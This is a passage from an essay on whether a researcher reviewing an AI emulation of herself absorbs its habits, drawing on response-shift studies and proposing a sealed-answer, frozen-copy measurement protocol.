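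Some essay markers stay quite steady for years. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that markers in one programme became slightly stricter on some qualities and moderately more lenient on others. The total effect on students was less than one point, on scales with ranges of 432 to 582 points. The report comes from a testing company, which has an interest in showing that markers are steady, and nobody had trained the students to imitate their markers. Still, it suggests that Marit's standards needn't drift much just because time passes.

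A researcher may also remember an old page better than an examiner remembers one essay among thousands. If Marit recognises the page and repeats her old mark from memory, comparing the two marks won't reveal a change in her standard.

### When patients' standards change

Doctors run into this problem when they ask patients to rate their own health before and after treatment. After months of severe pain, a patient may describe as "mild" a level of pain she once called "bad". Researchers call this change in what people mean by their ratings *response shift*.

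*Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* traces the term to a 1979 study by Howard and colleagues of a course meant to make people less dogmatic. Afterwards, participants rated themselves as more dogmatic than before, although in interviews they said the course had helped. Howard and colleagues suspected that participants had changed their idea of what counts as dogmatic. They proposed a *then-test*, in which people finish the course and then rate both how dogmatic they are now and how dogmatic they were before it. People presumably use the same standard for both ratings because they give them at the same time. If so, the difference between the original "before" rating and the remembered one measures how far the standard has moved.

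That difference can be large. Marmura, Getgood and Bryant (2026), in *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, followed 171 people who had knee surgery. On a scale from 0 (worst) to 100 (best), patients rated their symptoms at an average of 64 before the operation and 79 a year later. When they rated their pre-surgery symptoms again at one year, the average was 49. The improvement was therefore about 15 points by the original ratings and about 30 by the remembered ones. Across six measures, the average difference between the original and remembered ratings ranged from 3 to 18 points.

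Marmura and colleagues concede that some of this is probably faulty memory, and that no valid method exists for separating it from a change of standard. Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015), in *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, asked 24 cancer patients to think aloud while they answered. When the patients looked back, only 60 of their 162 answers described the same period and the same state of health as their original answers. The patients also changed standards within a sitting. One woman rated her current life against her life before cancer, then rated her life before treatment against her current one.

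It is also hard to say how common response shift is. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 150 studies, and 130 of them detected it. But those studies looked for 4,868 effects, or about 32 each. With 32 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, a study has an 81% chance of finding at least one effect by luck. A more informative figure is that 16.3% of all the effects showed a shift, about three times what luck would produce. Where researchers could measure a change in people's standards, it was typically 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, which is fairly small.

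Doctors need the then-test because a patient can't return to her knee's earlier condition to rate it again. Marit's old pages still exist, so she can mark them again, and the engineers don't have to rely on her memory. Sawatzky and colleagues describe a similar medical method, in which patients rate the same written description of someone's health at different times. Any change in the ratings must come from the patient, because the description hasn't changed.

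The engineers can get a similar fixed point by keeping a *frozen first version* of the emulation, a copy that they never retrain. In each round it answers new questions, and they mix its pages with the current version's. Marit has never seen these pages, so she can't repeat her old marks from memory. Suppose that in the first round she says she would have written 8 of the frozen version's 20 pages, and in the third round she says 15. The frozen version hasn't changed, so either the later questions suited it better or Marit has changed. The engineers can guard against the first possibility by assigning questions to rounds at random.

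Marit's marks for the frozen version could also fall because she has become used to a better current version. Patients likewise adjust their standards partly by comparing themselves with people in poorer health, according to *Response shifting*, a 2026 synthesis of 14 qualitative studies. Every page she reads by the frozen version also adds to her exposure, so the test itself may cause a little of the drift it is meant to detect.

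### Her new writing and other people's

Marit's new unaided pages are the most direct evidence of absorption. But their resemblance to the emulation's pages means little by itself, because the emulation is supposed to resemble her. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* dealt with a similar problem by comparing every participant's text with the same AI suggestion, whether or not the participant had seen it. Texts by people who hadn't seen the suggestion shared 9.3% of their words with it, since everyone was writing about the same short story. Texts by people who had seen it shared 10.8%. Only the difference of 1.5 percentage points could be due to the suggestion.

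The engineers could do the same with Marit's writing, using software that turns each text into a list of numbers. Let **b** be the average list for her baseline pages, **n** the average for her new pages, and **e** the average for the frozen version's pages. The share of the distance to the emulation that she has covered is

(**n** − **b**) · (**e** − **b**) / |**e** − **b**|²,

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. A share of 0.2 means she has moved a fifth of the way toward the emulation, and a negative share means she has moved away. To see how large a share can arise by chance, the engineers can split her baseline pages at random and calculate it for one half against the other.

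A positive share doesn't prove absorption either, because Marit might have moved that way without the emulation. She could be compared with a colleague, Ane, who works on the same problems but never reads the emulation's pages. If Marit's new writing has moved 0.20 of the way toward the emulation and Ane's has moved 0.15, a new paper or a new fashion in the field probably explains most of Marit's shift. But Ane has her own reasons for changing her mind, so several colleagues would be better than one. If the emulation becomes popular, it may be hard to find colleagues who haven't read it or papers it helped to write. Developers with emulations of several researchers could start the reviews at different, randomly chosen times and compare the researchers who have started with those still waiting.

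People who know Marit well could judge whether she has changed. Wellyanto and colleagues point out that the imitations in the Individual Turing Test were far more convincing to strangers than to people who knew the volunteer. But in the Personal Imitation Game, people relied on style, personality and facts about the person's life, none of which shows how someone weighs evidence. A better test would be to give colleagues two unlabelled pages by Marit, one old and one new, and ask which is closer to the emulation's way of arguing.

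Those colleagues may change along with her. *The measurement of response shift in patients with advanced prostate cancer* found signs of response shift in patients' partners too, sometimes when the patients showed none. If Marit's colleagues hear her new arguments every week, they will soon think of those arguments as typical of her.

### Reducing the influence

Marit already takes the easiest precaution, which is to answer each question before reading the emulation's replies. In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people for arguments to support a claim, for example that urine doesn't soothe a jellyfish sting. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the other half only after listing three ideas of their own. Those who began alone ended up with more ideas, and their ideas overlapped less with GPT-4's. Some of this difference was inevitable, because they had thought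 of at least three ideas before seeing any of GPT-4's.

Answering first doesn't stop people from moving toward an AI's answer afterwards. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue, saw an AI's estimate, and then gave a final one. Each 10-point increase in the AI's estimate went with a final estimate about 4.4 points higher. The experts moved toward the AI's estimate whether or not that made them more accurate. People in the face experiment also drifted despite answering first. Writing first is useful mainly because it gives the engineers a page that the current round's replies can't have influenced. They should retrain on that page instead of on anything Marit revises after reading the replies.

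Marit could also stop rewriting the emulation's pages and only rate them. People are more likely to claim an idea as their own after improving it, and writing with an AI moved opinions more than reading a list of its arguments. But rating alone doesn't rule out drift, since Glickman and Sharot's participants drifted without rewriting anything. The engineers would also learn less, because a "no" doesn't include what Marit would have written instead. They can get much of that from the page she writes unaided, so the loss may be small.

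If the engineers do need a finished page from the two of them, it matters who starts it. Hosanagar and Ahn (2024), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, had 285 students write a story of 1,000 words alone and, on another day, a second one with ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned each student one of three ways to divide the second task, then measured how similar the stories in each group were:

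| Who did what | Average similarity between stories |
|---|---|
| Student wrote alone | 0.647 |
| Student had the idea and made the outline, AI drafted and edited | 0.710 |
| Student and AI worked together throughout | 0.743 |
| AI did everything, student approved or rejected | 0.779 |

When Marit corrects a page the emulation wrote, her situation is closest to the bottom of the table, because the emulation has already chosen the argument and its order. She could instead write the outline and let the emulation fill in the prose. In Hosanagar and Ahn's study, that arrangement still made stories more alike, by about half as much as when the AI did everything. The study compared only those stories, not what the students wrote later without AI, so its results don't show which arrangement has the least lasting effect on the writer.

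The emulation could also give Marit notes instead of a finished page, since outlines influenced people's texts less than full answers did in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*. But that study used full answers for an analytical task and outlines for a creative one, so the task may explain the difference. And she could absorb a bad argument just as easily from notes.

Fewer exposures should help too, since the drift in the face experiment built up from block to block. In the simple model, though, if less review halves both absorption and correction, Marit still ends up just as far from her baseline, but takes longer to get there. To reduce how far she drifts, they have to learn more from each page she reads, or leave enough time between rounds for her to return to her own habits.

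Nobody knows how much time that would take, because none of these experiments compared exposures at different intervals. Longer gaps could even backfire, because people generally remember material better when they see it at intervals than all at once.

A second AI could also reword every page, including Marit's own, in the same plain style. *The Assistant Erased You* found that AI rewriting removes many of the signals that identify an author, so this should strengthen the blinding and spare her the emulation's favourite phrases. But she might pick up the rewording model's style instead, since she would read it all day. She would also still read the emulation's arguments, unless the rewording changed them, as it did in the student's essay on self-driving cars. And she couldn't judge whether the emulation had caught her voice. No experiment seems to have tested whether rewording reduces absorption.

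Developers could use each original for only a few rounds. In the model, with absorption at 0.05, correction at 0.15 and an initial gap of 10, Marit is 1.2 units from her baseline after three rounds and 2.2 after ten. But the emulation is 6.3 units from her baseline after three rounds and 3.3 after ten, so stopping early limits Marit's drift but leaves the developers with a less accurate emulation. They can't replace Marit with a new researcher, because the new researcher would be the original only for an emulation of herself.

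Retraining the emulation only on text Marit wrote before she was exposed to it would do the most to break the loop. Nothing she absorbed from the emulation would then get back into it, and her verdicts would be used only to test it. But training can exaggerate slight biases in its data, as it did in the face experiment. The emulation also wouldn't learn from a year of corrections. And Marit has probably used ordinary chatbots for years, so even her old text may contain habits she got from an AI.

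Warnings did nothing for people who wrote with the biased autocomplete, but showing Marit the influence while she writes might help. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* describes an editor where writers paste in any AI text they have consulted, and bars beside the page show how closely their draft matches it. Only four students have used it. One tried to lower the bars, while another decided from them that there was room to rely on the AI more. Marit's bars would be hard to interpret, because her writing should match a working emulation's even if she hasn't drifted. If she tried to lower them, she might reword an argument she had absorbed without dropping it, or give up habits that were hers to begin with.

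### Sixty sealed answers and three rounds

These checks work better together, because each leaves open an explanation that another can rule out. One way to combine them is as follows.

1. Before exposure, Marit writes answers to 60 questions that somebody else has chosen. She answers ten of them a second time some weeks later, which shows how much her answers vary anyway. The engineers divide the questions at random into three sets of 20, seal the answers, and never use these questions in the ordinary review.
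2. She also marks 60 pages by other people, twice each.
3. The engineers set aside a frozen copy of the first version of the emulation.
4. Marit then reviews the emulation for three rounds in the usual way. At the end of each round she answers one set of 20 questions again, unaided. She also marks 20 of the old pages, 20 new pages by the frozen version and 20 by the current version, all mixed together without labels.
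5. The frozen and current versions answer the same 20 questions. The engineers open Marit's sealed answers to them, and colleagues who don't know who wrote what compare all four sets.
6. Ane, who never reads the emulation, answers the 60 questions at the start and one set again in each round.

Suppose the gap between Marit and the emulation starts at 10 and falls to 5.1 after three rounds. On the simple model's scale, the distances might be any of these:

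| What happened | Current emulation to Marit now | Current emulation to sealed answers | Frozen version to Marit now | Ane's shift toward the emulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the emulation improved | 5.1 | 5.1 | 10 | 0 |
| Only Marit moved, by absorption | 5.1 | 10 | 5.1 | 0 |
| Only Marit moved, along with her whole field | 5.1 | 10 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| Both moved (absorption 0.05, correction 0.15) | 5.1 | 6.3 | 8.8 | 0 |

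The ordinary score uses only the first column of numbers, which is the same in every case, so it can't distinguish between them. If the emulation has improved, it gets closer to the sealed answers, while the frozen version stays the same distance from Marit. If Marit has moved, the frozen version gets closer to her even though it hasn't changed. Ane's answers help show whether Marit would have moved anyway.

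The old pages also help check Marit's marking. If only the emulation has improved, she should mark them about as she did before. If she has absorbed its habits, she should pass more of the old pages that share those habits, such as those that cover a certain risk in one sentence, but not more of the others. If she now passes more old pages of every kind, she has probably just become more lenient.

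Some results would stay ambiguous. If Marit has changed for private reasons that happen to bring her closer to the emulation, Ane won't show the same change, and Marit's will look like absorption. Natural change in some other direction is easier to spot, because her new answers will differ from the sealed ones without coming closer to the frozen version. The distances also can't show whether she absorbed a mistake or learned something true, so outside experts have to check her reasons.

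Twenty pages is also a small sample. Suppose that in the first round Marit says she would have written about half of the frozen version's 20 pages. Her count would have to change by about 6 pages before the engineers could rule out luck at the usual threshold, and the true change would have to be about 9 pages for them to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If ten researchers went through the same three rounds and their results were roughly independent, an average change of about 2 pages in 20 would be enough to rule out luck. That could show whether originals tend to drift, but not which of the ten had drifted.

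### Questions the archive can't answer

The sealed answers run out after the third round. The developers could start with more, but if each answer takes two hours, 60 already take Marit three working weeks. She can't add to the archive later, because by then she has read the emulation's output.

She also can't answer questions that nobody has thought of yet. If somebody invents a new training method in August, an archive from January contains nothing about it. The person choosing the questions could include some imaginary methods, but real ones will differ from them in ways that matter. Developers want the emulation for such new problems, and it could match all 60 sealed answers and still get the first new problem wrong.

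Even the questions in the archive go out of date. Suppose an experiment in June shows that one of Marit's January answers was wrong. A good emulation should now disagree with that answer, but it would be marked wrong for doing so. The engineers could tell the emulation to use only what people knew in January, but an emulation rebuilt on a newer language model may be no better than a person at ignoring later findings. Colleagues could instead remove questions that new evidence has made outdated. They would have to do this before seeing the emulation's answers, because otherwise they could excuse any mistake by saying that the field had moved on.
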